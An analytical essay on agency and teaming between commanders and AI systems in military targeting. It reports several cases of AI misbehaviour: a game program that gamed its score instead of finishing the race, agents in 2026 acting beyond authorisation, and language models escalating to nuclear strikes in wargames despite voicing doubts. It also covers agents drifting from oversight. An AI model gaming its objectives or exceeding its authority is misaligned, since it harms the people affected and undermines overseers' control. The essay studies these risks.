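Real systems have scored well on the measure they were given without achieving the goal it was meant to represent. In 2016, OpenAI reported on a program it had trained to play a boat-racing game in which players earned points by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, circled there, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

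Better numbers would help at the farm, but the commander's purpose also shifts during the day. Refugees may come onto the road, or the artillery battery may have only two shells left. The commander can notice that the rule set that morning no longer serves its purpose, whereas the software keeps applying the same cut-off until someone changes it.

A language model can be run as an AI agent, which takes a series of actions with software tools. It has the same parts in a looser arrangement. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train the model to predict text, and then to give answers that people prefer or that pass automatic checks. To turn it into an agent, they connect it to a program that runs a loop. The program gives the model an instruction, such as "establish whether this vehicle is a launcher", and a list of tools. The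 model writes a request to use one of them, perhaps to retrieve yesterday's drone pictures of the farm. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the loop repeats until the model writes a final report.

The objective now comes from both the rewards in training, which shaped the model's habits, and the instruction, which states a task in ordinary words rather than as a score. The training program used the reward to change the weights, and the finished model may never receive any, so describing the model as wanting reward is misleading. The habits and the instruction can conflict. In 2026, several developers reported that their AI agents had acted beyond what people had authorised.

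### Does this count as agency?

On Daniel Dennett's view, a commander could properly talk about what software wants and believes. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) compares three ways of predicting what a system will do. The first works from its physics and the second from its design. The third, which Dennett called the intentional stance, assumes that the system will do whatever is rational given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Nobody could predict a chess computer's next move from the voltages in its circuits, but a good player can often guess it by asking what someone who wanted to win would do. Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour, and that having them involves nothing more.

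Critics object that a thermostat would then believe that the room is cold. Dennett accepted a minimal version of this, but replied that we can predict a thermostat's behaviour just as well from its design, so talk of beliefs adds nothing. We do need such talk to predict what people and chess computers will do. The launcher software falls between these cases. Assuming that it "wants to find launchers" usually predicts its reports, but not mistakes like the one over the painted roof, which only someone who knows how the network works would expect.

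Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders define agency without reference to beliefs or desires. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they count a system as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can alter the rules by which it changes. Whether a system meets these criteria depends on what the observer can see, which they call the level of abstraction. An engineer who sees fixed weights will conclude that the launcher detector cannot alter its rules. An operator who sees only the reports and receives an updated version every month may conclude that it adapts. Floridi has since described AI as agency without intelligence, because engineers have built systems that can act successfully without understanding anything. This fits the boat program, which scored well without any notion of a race.

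Others think this leaves out what makes something an agent. John Haugeland complained in 1979 that computers don't give a damn. He meant that nothing is at stake for them, and concluded that they could not properly understand stories about people who do have something at stake. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde give this idea a biological form, defining an agent as something that keeps itself in existence and acts by standards that come from its need to survive. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is an agent in this sense because it needs food to survive, but the launcher software is not, because a wrong report is bad for the soldiers and the farmer but not for the software.

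Peter Layton applies a similar idea to war in *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, a 2025 RUSI commentary. He argues that war is a contest of wills, and that AI has no passion, creativity or politics and arguably cannot understand what a human will is. He draws on Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, rather than on tests of AI systems. Haugeland's version, by contrast, could be tested. Language models now answer questions about such stories well, which counts against Haugeland, although his defenders can reply that answering correctly is not the same as understanding.

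People disagree about what counts as an agent partly because they use the word for different purposes. An engineer who has to contain a system can call it an agent with little harm, and may be more careful as a result, since the word implies that the system will find methods nobody planned. Someone asking who should answer for a farmer's death needs a narrower definition. Floridi and Sanders allow for this, because they hold that an artificial agent can be the source of a wrong without being responsible for it.

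### Testing the usual contrasts

Writers on military AI often repeat a short list of differences between people and machines. Bode presents the list only as a starting point. It includes the claims that machines cannot say "I don't know", focus on details at the expense of the big picture, and don't understand the world. Two of the works she cites for these claims date from 2012 and 2021. Layton's commentary for RUSI adds that machine learning optimises a task while "unconcerned about what the task is". Some of these claims describe the systems of 2025 and 2026 better than others.

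Current models can produce the words "I don't know". In figures that OpenAI published in September 2025, one of its newer models declined to answer 52% of a set of hard factual questions, while an older one declined 1%. The older model answered slightly more questions correctly (24% against 22%), but it answered 75% wrongly, compared with 26% for the newer one. OpenAI's researchers blamed the guessing largely on training and tests that reward a lucky guess more than an admission of ignorance. If they are right, the inability to admit ignorance came from the training objective and is not inherent to machines.

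Acting on a doubt seems to be harder than expressing one. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers and assess the situation and themselves in writing before each move. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and in the same turn it escalated to threatening a strategic nuclear strike. People also ignore their own warnings, but a commander who sees a doubt on the screen might reasonably, and in this case wrongly, assume that the system has allowed for it.

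Layton's description of machines as only optimising a given task has mixed support. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, a September 2026 article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, describes a game in which AI models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. In the first two versions, the models set their own agendas and the states avoided war. The designers then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the conflict escalated to nuclear use. The models could therefore set aims without being given any, which Layton's description leaves out. Yet a one-sentence instruction seems to have ended their earlier restraint, much as his description would suggest. The designers ran each version only a few times and caution that they cannot tell which feature of the game made the difference.

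The claim that machines lack context is also only partly true. A language model can use the rules of engagement and a week of patrol reports in its answer, which ordinary image-recognition software cannot. But it still won't have local knowledge that nobody has written down, such as the farmer's habit of parking by the barn on market days. Context that should make no difference can also affect a model's answers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just rerunning it, changed the decision. In another study it cites, some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

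Wording sways people too. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), 72% of participants preferred a health programme that would save 200 of 600 people for certain over a gamble, but only 22% preferred it when it was described as one in which 400 would die. By Bratman's standard, though, a system whose choice changes from one run to the next has not settled on anything, and a subordinate who behaved that way would be of little use in mission command.

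### People and models in the same crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave people and language models the same choices so that their decisions could be compared fairly. The human players were 214 people with national-security backgrounds, who worked in 48 teams advising the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. In the first move, Chinese militia boats surround an American carrier group, and the team proposes a response and sets rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team plans for China's reaction. The two moves offer 21 possible actions in total. The researchers gave the same briefing to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and had each model simulate the discussion in six-person teams, with 80 games for each set-up.

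GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions at frequencies that did not differ significantly from the experts', compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were no closer to the experts. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the new weapon for automated targeting. After a restrained first move, the experts were less likely to take aggressive action in the second (a probability of 0.65) than GPT-4 (0.73) or GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o (both about 0.85).

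The models also reached their choices differently. The simulated players hardly ever disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to discuss the matter. Describing all of a team's members as strict pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the team's actions. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, which put American lives first and avoiding escalation third, as if the first priority had outweighed the third. These models are several generations old, and their exact numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

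More recent comparisons have used better models but less closely matched people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) used four exercises written for graduate students in the United States, about the Arctic, the Middle East, Taiwan and a wildfire. Six models, including ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, received the same reading and options as the students. For each country or organisation, the players picked one economic, one security and one political action, each from a list of three to six. In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In the second round, which the wildfire exercise did not have, this fell to between 16% and 33%.

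Random picks from lists of that length would match between 17% and 33% of the time, so by the second round the models' choices hardly predicted the students' at all. The researchers measured agreement rather than the quality of the choices, so this doesn't show that the models chose worse. Only one group of students seems to have played each part, so it is unknown how often a second group would have agreed with the first. Both students and models chose harsher actions as the crises went on, though the models explained their choices mostly in terms of cooperation and stability.

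*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports a wargame in which experienced officials played against a model rather than in the same role as it. In November 2025, 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers faced an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT playing Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model responded with armed coastguard ships, a protest at the UN Security Council, a ban on Arctic oil exports and staged media footage. The attachés then split over whether to press on.

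Attachés and outside specialists on Russia found much of this realistic but too cautious, since the model never made a nuclear threat or a disproportionate gesture. They also had trouble identifying a goal behind its moves, such as a proposed UN conference on the Arctic environment that served no evident Russian aim. In effect, they wanted an answer to Anscombe's question. The model's short rationales tended to describe what a move accomplished without explaining why it was better than the alternatives. Wolfe attributes this partly to the prompt, which never asked about alternatives, and the excessive caution partly to the prompt's penalty for escalation. A better prompt might have produced reasons, or at least text that resembled them.

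Payne used no human players, so his results show how models respond to pressure but not whether people would have done better. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games over 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that made a concession.

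The deadlines in Payne's games most closely resemble the commander's two minutes. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a time limit and in all games with one. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them, but the change was large. The other models forecast from GPT-5.2's earlier restraint that it would keep holding back, and in several games they lost to its sudden nuclear escalation. People who take the intentional stance towards a system make the same mistake when its behaviour depends on a condition that has not varied before.

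Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) points out that Payne's scenarios were extreme and that he did not use the companies' strongest models. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, in War on the Rocks (2026), write that such games offer little insight into a nuclear conflict that people control. They attribute the escalation to training text that contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. The Red and Blue games suggest that the objective caused it instead. If so, a commander could reduce the danger by changing an instruction, whereas a bias from the training text would remain under any instruction.

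In *Position*, Matlin (2026) proposes using open-ended games to test models, but keeping the results out of military planning until someone has made an auditable case that relying on them is safe. In some of these games, a model both plays a side and decides what its moves achieve, so a move can succeed in the simulation because the model described it persuasively.

### Prediction and judgement

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay proposed a division of labour between humans and machines in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). A decision needs data, a prediction of what is the case or will happen, a judgement of what the possible outcomes are worth, and an action. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which increases demand for whatever people use with it, so they expect good data and human judgement to become more valuable in war. In the launcher example, "one in ten of these is a launcher" is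 a prediction, while "one lorry is as bad as four launchers are good" is a judgement that drone footage cannot supply.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work where the data are good and the judgement is clear, as in some routine logistics. Where the data are good but the judgement is difficult, they see a role for human-machine teams. They call automation premature where the judgement is clear but the data are poor. An example would be an order to destroy every launcher when the only information is a radio signal from the next field. Where the data are poor and the judgement is difficult, they leave the decision to people.

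Prediction and judgement are harder to separate in practice. The engineers who set the penalty for a false alarm at 0.05 made a judgement about lorries, probably without thinking of it as one, and the commander received it as a prediction. Developers also train language models on people's ratings of answers, so the models in effect learn to predict human judgements. If those predictions were good enough, a model could supply the number four as well. The second round of the student exercises suggests that they are not yet good enough in a developing crisis. In *Myth, Power, and Agency* by Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues (2025), Lindsay adds that even a fully automated drone depends on people to write its targeting instructions and decide to send it.

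Lindsay also warns against idealising those people. He takes his examples from the *Iliad*, where Achilles stops fighting because he resents his commander, then returns in a rage after a friend's death and kills unarmed men. Soldiers still care about status, loyalty and revenge, and Lindsay expects AI to amplify these passions more than it restrains them. He offers this as a conjecture, and his evidence is mostly literary, but it is consistent with the calculation in the launcher case. A commander who lost a friend to a launcher last week might come to feel that hitting a lorry is only as bad as hitting a launcher is good. The cut-off for a strike would then fall from 80% to 50%, even though the software's prediction would be the same.

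## Can a machine be a member of a team?

In Goldfarb and Lindsay's scheme, machines predict and people judge, but they can divide a job this way without being a team. A farmer and a baker divide the work of producing bread and may never meet. The debate about military teaming started from the claim that teammates need shared aims, mutual predictability and answerability. Philosophers have looked for what turns separate acts into a joint one. Engineers have looked for what a machine must do before people can work with it, and their conditions are easier to meet than the philosophers'.

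### Acting together

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts an example by the philosopher John Searle. People scattered across a park run to a shelter because it has started to rain. In another version, dancers make the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are acting together, and Searle concluded that the difference lies in what the people intend. If he is right, nobody can tell whether a commander and a piece of software are acting together just by watching them carry out a strike.

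Michael Bratman extended his theory of plans to groups in *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992). *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists the three features of such activity as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. The partners must also intend their detailed plans to fit together. If one person intends to paint a house green and another intends to paint it purple, they don't yet share an intention to paint it. Plans that fit by accident aren't enough, because the partners must be disposed to restore the fit if it breaks down. They may have different reasons for taking part, as rival political parties do when they pass a law together.

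The launcher software meets these conditions unevenly. The commander responds to its reports, but an ordinary detector gives the same label whether the commander is planning a strike or an evacuation. An AI agent is more responsive, since it will change what it does next if the commander tells it to look at yesterday's pictures. As for plans, the commander decided to fire near farms only if two sources agreed, while the software reports any vehicle with more than about a 5% chance of being a launcher. These plans fit together as long as the commander checks every report. But if the commander adopted a stricter rule, the software would keep reporting as before.

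Support is a harder test. In one of Bratman's examples, two people sing a duet, but neither would help if the other lost the tune. He counts this as something they do together intentionally, but not as cooperation. Software that has the bearing of the radio signal but doesn't display it also fails to help, though unlike a singer who withholds help, it has no notion that anyone needs it. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* adds a condition from Bratman's later work, that each partner's intention persists only if the other's does. If the commander gave up the search and left, a fellow soldier would stop too or ask why, but the detector would keep labelling vehicles.

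These conditions may be too strict for armies. Bratman (2008) confines his account to small groups in which no member has authority over the others, which excludes almost every military unit. A conscript who doesn't care who wins can still carry ammunition reliably. If the conditions exclude the conscript too, failing them doesn't set software apart from every human soldier. But the conscript understands what the others are trying to do and could come to share their aim.

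### Joint intention

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque wanted a definition that programmers could use. In *Teamwork* (1991), they hold that a team jointly intends a result if its members all want it, all believe that they haven't yet achieved it, and remain committed until they all believe that it is achieved, impossible or no longer worth pursuing. A member who privately finds out that the goal is impossible can stop working towards it, but must then try to tell the others. For example, if two drivers travel in convoy because only one knows the way, and the leader finds the road closed, the leader can't go home without trying to tell the other driver.

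Programmers left the duty to notify out of some early military simulations. Milind Tambe (1997) described simulated helicopter pilots that each had a detailed plan for their own role. In one run, the scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for the scout's message that the way ahead was clear. Tambe then built a program, based largely on joint intentions, that made the simulated pilots keep track of the team's goal and tell one another when it changed.

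Suppose the link to the radio receiver fails and the launcher software keeps displaying the last bearing. By this definition, the software has failed as a teammate. Engineers can fix this by adding a line on the screen that reads "radio data four minutes old", without settling whether the software intends anything. In Tambe's program, a "belief" is an entry in memory. Someone who accepts Dennett's account of belief may think this is enough, but Haugeland would reply that the program reports failure without caring whether anyone succeeds.

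### The conditions for a team player

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) treats the question as a design problem and sets four requirements for joint activity. The parties must enter a "Basic Compact", a mostly unspoken agreement to work together, repair misunderstandings and signal before dropping out. They must also be able to predict one another, be able to redirect one another, and maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share.

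People put a lot of effort into establishing common ground. At an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, an important event appeared on the large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he telephoned to make sure. At the farm, an analyst may know that the farmer parks by the barn on market days but not have the exact position of the radio signal. The software has the position but lacks the information about market days, and nothing prompts the analyst to mention it.

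The detector is predictable in a narrow sense, because it always gives the same picture the same label, but the commander still can't foresee an error caused by a painted roof. According to Klein and colleagues, making a machine more adaptable can make it less predictable, since its partners have more behaviour to anticipate. They also warn that people often predict what teammates will do by asking what they themselves would do, which seldom works with machines.

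To redirect the software, the commander needs a way to raise the cut-off near farms to 80% without calling an engineer. Klein and colleagues recommend "policies", limits that people can change while the system is running. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, also ask that users be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily. Team members must be able to direct each other, so the software should also draw the commander's attention to the distance between the signal and the vehicle.

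It is difficult to design a machine that warns its team in time that it is reaching its limits. An autopilot can compensate for ice on one wing so smoothly that the crew notices nothing until the autopilot can no longer cope. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues note that it will typically sound too early or too late. Coordination also takes time. If the commander has 120 seconds and spends 30 asking the software for its sources and 60 calling the radio section, 30 remain for the decision.

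Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into a Basic Compact. They accepted that machines might one day be team members in the way "a young child or a novice can be". Language models have since removed some of the obstacles they listed. A model can restate an order in its own words, question it, or propose a different goal. It can also promise to report a lost radio feed, but the promise is of little use unless the program around the model checks the feed.

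### Tool or teammate

Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass doubted that better engineering would be enough to make robots teammates. In *Can robots be teammates?* (2007), they took their standard from research on human teams, whose members share goals and mental models, trust one another and put the group's needs before their own. People come to trust one another partly by seeing what each is willing to give up. A robot has no needs to put second, so it can't give that evidence, although one could argue that it is an ideal member because it never has a reason to defect. Groom and Nass preferred to design robots to complement people rather than imitate human teammates.

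The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman adds that the word "teammate" leads designers to build the wrong thing. He argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that a system can be highly automated and still leave its user in control. A digital camera sets focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer can preview the result and override any setting. A similar design for the commander might be a map that shows the vehicle, the signal and the gap between them, with a control for the cut-off. Designers who have a teammate in mind may instead build a voice that says "launcher, high confidence" without mentioning the gap.

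The tool view also had support in the American defence establishment. A 2012 task force report, quoted in James Johnson's *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds* (2023), warned against treating uncrewed systems as if they could reason about morality, because this distracts from designing proper rules of engagement.

A US National Academies committee chaired by Mica Endsley took the opposite view in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report for the US Air Force. The committee found it useful to treat people and AI systems as a team when their tasks depend on each other, because research on teams then shows what information each needs and when. Its claim was about function, and it did not treat machines as the equals of people. It wanted people to stay in charge. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues similarly want machines that work "less like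 tools and more like teammates", and make interdependence the starting point for design.

Teams of people and dogs offer a good argument that a machine can be a member of a team. Elizabeth Phillips and colleagues (2016) proposed human-animal teams as a model for human-robot teams. A dog that searches for explosives doesn't understand the war and can't be court-martialed, yet handlers call the pair a team. They learn to read the dog's signals and know when it is tired. So a member doesn't have to be answerable, as long as somebody on the team is. But the comparison makes machines seem more like teammates than they are, because a dog, unlike a machine, can be hurt, wants its handler's approval, and belongs to a species that people have bred for thousands of years to work with them.

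The tool view and the functional view differ mainly over which mistake is more likely, and less over machines themselves. Shneiderman fears that users will credit the software with judgement it lacks. The committee fears that designers who think of the software as a tool will neglect what information it should give its user, and when. Shneiderman's advice fits an ordinary detector, which is similar enough to a camera. It is harder to apply to an AI agent that moves a drone while the commander is looking at something else, because the commander does not see the result in advance.

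### What each does best

Military planners often avoid the question by giving people and machines the tasks that each does best. The idea goes back to a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. According to the report, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, repeating tasks, storing information briefly, reasoning deductively, calculating and doing many things at once. Engineers later called such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Bode notes that the Ministry of Defence still uses the principle to decide which tasks to automate.

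Some entries are out of date, since machines now recognise many patterns better than people do and store far more. According to Bode, Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected to the method itself in 2002, arguing that such lists presume fixed strengths and weaknesses. When a planner gives a person's task to a machine, the rest of the work changes too and can fail in new ways, though the planner expects it to stay the same.

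Suppose an analyst watched the drone pictures of the farm all day before the software arrived. The software watches faster and never gets bored, so the planners give it that task. They leave the analyst to check its reports because people are better with context. But the analyst learned about market days by watching on days when nothing happened. A new analyst who has spent a few months seeing only the vehicles that the software flags lacks that context. People may also do the new job badly. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth simulated radar watching by having people watch a clock hand for rare double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour.

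Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou defended the list in 2014 as a simple approximation that captures the main pattern in what engineers automate. Their defence is compatible with Dekker and Woods's objection, because the list can be accurate about whether people or machines count vehicles faster and still be a poor guide to how the headquarters will work after the counting is automated.

### Agency between people and machines

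If each party's abilities change once they work together, it may be a mistake to look for agency in either alone, as Bode concludes. She uses the term "actant" for any person or thing that takes part in a process. The term comes from actor-network theory, a school of sociology that traces how people and objects jointly produce events. On this view, agency lies in the relations between actants, so it can shift as those relations change. BISA's *Who acts?*, a June 2026 conference abstract, similarly describes agency in military AI as something people and AI systems constitute jointly.

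Bode arranges practices along a spectrum from more human to more machine agency. The same launcher software could fall at different points on this spectrum. In one headquarters, the commander looks at the picture and the bearing and forms a view before seeing the label. In another, the commander sees the label first and has time only to agree. Bode proposes that armed forces map their practices in this way, track them over time, and decide where a shift towards the machine is acceptable. She expects such a shift to be less of a problem in data processing than in nominating targets.

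In the collection by Csernatoni and colleagues, she explains why she prefers to discuss agency instead of control. "Human control" suggests that only the person influences the machine, whereas "agency" lets us also ask how the machine influences the person. This is the main strength of her account, because it helps explain how a headquarters can come to rely on a label without anyone deciding that it should. Her account also covers the engineers, whose choice of penalty for false alarms affects every later decision.

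The definition of an actant is very wide, though. The barn counts as one too, since the vehicle looked suspicious partly because it was beside the barn. The spectrum also depends on telling human and machine contributions apart, a contrast that Bode accepts only as a starting point, so the spectrum is usable but imprecise. Her account is more useful for tracing influence than for deciding whether a machine is a team member. She still wants people to exercise agency over the use of force and makes no such demand of machines, so the two don't have equal standing even in her account.

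### The team as an actor

Peter Layton's RUSI commentary makes the boldest claim, that human-machine teams are "truly new actors" in war. Layton reasons that people and AI share the thinking in such a team, and that the result differs from human thought alone. He predicts that these teams will tend to prefer positional warfare, which wears the enemy down from favourable ground, to manoeuvre, which aims to break the enemy's will. His reason is that machines handle quantities well, and losses of men and equipment are easier to count than an enemy commander's surprise. He suggests that Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines battlefield information, may have contributed to the move towards positional fighting in 2023, though he calls this "conceivable, but unprovable". Minefields and constant drone surveillance are more direct explanations.

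Layton describes the team's agency as the sum of human and artificial intelligence. A sum contains nothing that its parts lack, so this description does not show that the team is a new actor. Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a better argument that a group can be one in *Group Agency* (2011), although their groups consist of people. Suppose that a headquarters consults two analysts and the software, and will strike a vehicle only if it is a launcher and the road is clear of civilians.

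| | Is it a launcher? | Is the road clear? | Strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone analyst | Yes | No | No |
| Radio analyst | No | Yes | No |
| Software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the headquarters follows the majority on the two questions, it strikes, although both analysts oppose the strike. If it follows the majority in the last column, it refuses to strike while holding that both conditions are met. To stay consistent, a group must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. List and Pettit conclude that a group that stays consistent in this way over time, and acts on its views, is an agent in its own right, even though it consists only of its members and their organisation.

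Adding the software changes what this headquarters believes, because without it the analysts are split one to one on each question. But a coin toss in the software's row could have had the same effect, so a machine can alter a group's view without being an agent. Real staffs also advise more often than they vote, and a single commander can keep the views consistent. Even where the whole headquarters is an agent, its parts don't have to share its aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a graduate student whose physics grant came from the American space programme but who had no interest in beating the Soviet Union. The software could likewise be part of a group agent without being a teammate.

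### What the word does to people

People may treat a machine as a teammate even if philosophers conclude that it cannot be one. In 1996, Nass and two colleagues had people rank objects by their usefulness for survival in a desert and then compare rankings with a computer. Some participants heard that they and the computer would receive a joint score. This made them rate its information more highly than the other participants did and move their own rankings closer to the computer's, even though the computer itself was no better.

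James Walliser and colleagues (2019) tested the label more directly, by presenting a partner as either a teammate or a tool. The teammate label improved how participants felt about the work and how they behaved towards the partner, but not how well they performed. In a second experiment, agreeing goals and roles with the partner beforehand did improve performance. No lives were at stake in these laboratory tasks, but the results suggest that preparation is the useful part of teamwork. A commander could settle with the operators in advance what "launcher" on the screen means, whether or not they call the software a teammate.

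Johnson uses a psychological theory with three factors to explain why soldiers are especially likely to see human qualities in machines. People understand other people better than they understand machines, so they explain machines in human terms. They do this more when they urgently need to make sense of a machine's behaviour, and also when they are lonely. All three factors apply to a soldier at an isolated post who depends on a system that nobody can fully explain. Some developers encourage this tendency because it can make people more willing to cooperate with a machine.

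Johnson warns that soldiers may mistake a machine's speed and accuracy for tactical competence and put in less effort, or feel less responsible for what the team does. They may also protect a machine more carefully than they would an enemy soldier. He concedes in a footnote that members of all-human teams also value one another above the enemy, but he finds this more troubling when the teammate is a machine. He also describes the reverse process, in which people who feel no need to understand others come to see them as less than human. Distance alone doesn't cause this, since by his account drone pilots often form strong emotional bonds with the people they target.

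Little of this comes from studies of soldiers. Johnson relies mainly on civilian research and calls much of his discussion speculative. The claim that seeing machines as human leads to riskier behaviour rests on anecdotes, he writes, and does not justify a ban on human-like design. In one of the few military studies, Julie Carpenter interviewed American bomb-disposal personnel, some of whom named their robots and felt sad or angry when they lost one. They told her this did not affect their decisions about sending a robot into danger.

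### When the machine revises its plans

Most conditions for a team assume that a partner, once understood, stays much the same. Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness divides what a person needs to know into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. At the farm, this means seeing a vehicle, understanding that it is probably a launcher, and projecting that it will fire or leave within two minutes. Team members' awareness has to match well enough for them to coordinate, and talking and cross-checking are supposed to improve the match over time.

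Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that this last expectation can fail when the machine is an AI agent. Suppose the commander tells an agent to find out whether the vehicle is a launcher. The agent retrieves yesterday's pictures, finds similar tracks on another road, and sends the drone to follow them, leaving the farm out of view. Each step is reasonable, but the commander expected the drone to stay where it was. Early steps like this one narrow later options, and the agent may have taken several more steps before anyone notices.

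Lou and colleagues therefore want "projection congruence", meaning that people and machines have similar expectations of the future and similar priorities within it. Agreement on the facts doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the commander and the agent both put the chance of a launcher at 30%. By the commander's values, a strike is worth (0.3 × 1) − (0.7 × 4) = −2.5. If the agent applies the engineers' penalty for false alarms to the strike, it gets (0.3 × 1) − (0.7 × 0.05) = 0.265. The commander would hold fire, but the agent would recommend the strike.

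More interaction may widen such a gap. If the commander accepts a label in a hurry and the agent stores it as confirmed, the agent can cite it as evidence in tomorrow's report. A correction can also go out of date if an update, a new instruction or stored memories change how the agent behaves. Because the agent's reports remain fluent, the commander may feel well informed while losing track of how it reaches its conclusions. Lou and colleagues call this "oversight decoupling".

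Lou and colleagues propose delegating in stages. The agent would need fresh approval before it went beyond its original task, committed resources irreversibly or passed work to another system. It could then search stored pictures freely but would have to ask before moving the drone. Klein and colleagues' point that coordination takes time and effort applies here, because three requests of 20 seconds each would use up half of the two minutes. Lou and colleagues offer a theory and research questions but no experiment, and they consider only one person working with one agent. Some of the changes they describe also happen outside the machine. When a model's weights are fixed, many week-to-week changes come from people who update it or rewrite its instructions, and a commander could insist on hearing about those beforehand.

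A subordinate under mission command also changes plans without asking. Lou and colleagues reply that shared norms and accountability limit how far people depart from a plan. A lieutenant who considered moving the drone would know she might have to justify it that evening, and could leave it over the farm for that reason. Engineers and commanders have to set an AI agent's limits themselves, before they know which plan it will try to change.

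## Do people and machines decide better together than apart?

The headquarters needs to know if decisions improve when a commander and the launcher software make them together. The two show complementarity if the pair does better than either would alone. This is a harder test than whether the software helps the commander. Suppose the commander alone judges 70% of vehicles correctly, the software alone 90%, and the two together 85%. The software has raised the commander's accuracy by 15 points, but the pair is still five points less accurate than the software alone. An armed force may have legal or moral reasons to keep a person in the decision despite that loss of accuracy.

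### When a supervisor helps

Suppose the software labels 1,000 vehicles as launchers and is right about 900 of them. A supervisor reviews every label, wrongly overrides 5% of the correct ones and corrects 30% of the errors. The supervisor introduces 45 errors and fixes 30, so the pair is right about 885 vehicles, 15 fewer than the software alone. At that override rate, the supervisor would improve accuracy only by correcting more than 45 of the software's 100 errors.

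In general, let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *w* the share of its correct answers that the supervisor wrongly overrides, and *c* the share of its errors that the supervisor corrects. The pair's accuracy is

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

which is higher than *a* only if

c ÷ w > a ÷ (1 − a)

To improve on a machine that is right 90% of the time, a supervisor must correct its errors at more than nine times the rate at which he or she overrides its correct answers. For a machine that is right 70% of the time, the ratio must exceed only about 2.3. At 99% it must exceed 99, so a supervisor who wrongly overrides even 2% of the correct answers cannot help, even by catching every error. More accurate machines are therefore harder for people to improve on. Complementarity also requires the pair to beat the person alone, which is the harder condition when the person is more accurate than the machine.

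This formula gives all mistakes equal weight, but the commander considers striking one lorry as bad as striking four launchers is good. If the headquarters struck all 1,000 vehicles, it would score 900 − (100 × 4) = 500. With the supervisor, it strikes 855 launchers and 70 lorries and scores 855 − (70 × 4) = 575. The pair is less accurate than the software but better by the commander's values, because sparing 30 lorries outweighs missing 45 launchers. Most experiments report accuracy or a similar measure, so their results don't apply directly to decisions in which one kind of error is much worse.

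People can also divide the cases with a machine instead of reviewing all its answers. Suppose the software is confident about 80% of vehicles and right about 95% of those, but right about only 70% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is again 90%. A person who is right about 80% of vehicles of either kind is a worse judge than the software, but would still improve the result by deciding only the uncertain cases:

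(0.8 × 0.95) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.92

This works only if the software's confidence is a good guide to where it makes mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes such a case in fact-checking. An AI system judged the accuracy of sentences better than a typical person did, but people did better on a subset the researchers chose by the system's confidence.

### What the experiments found

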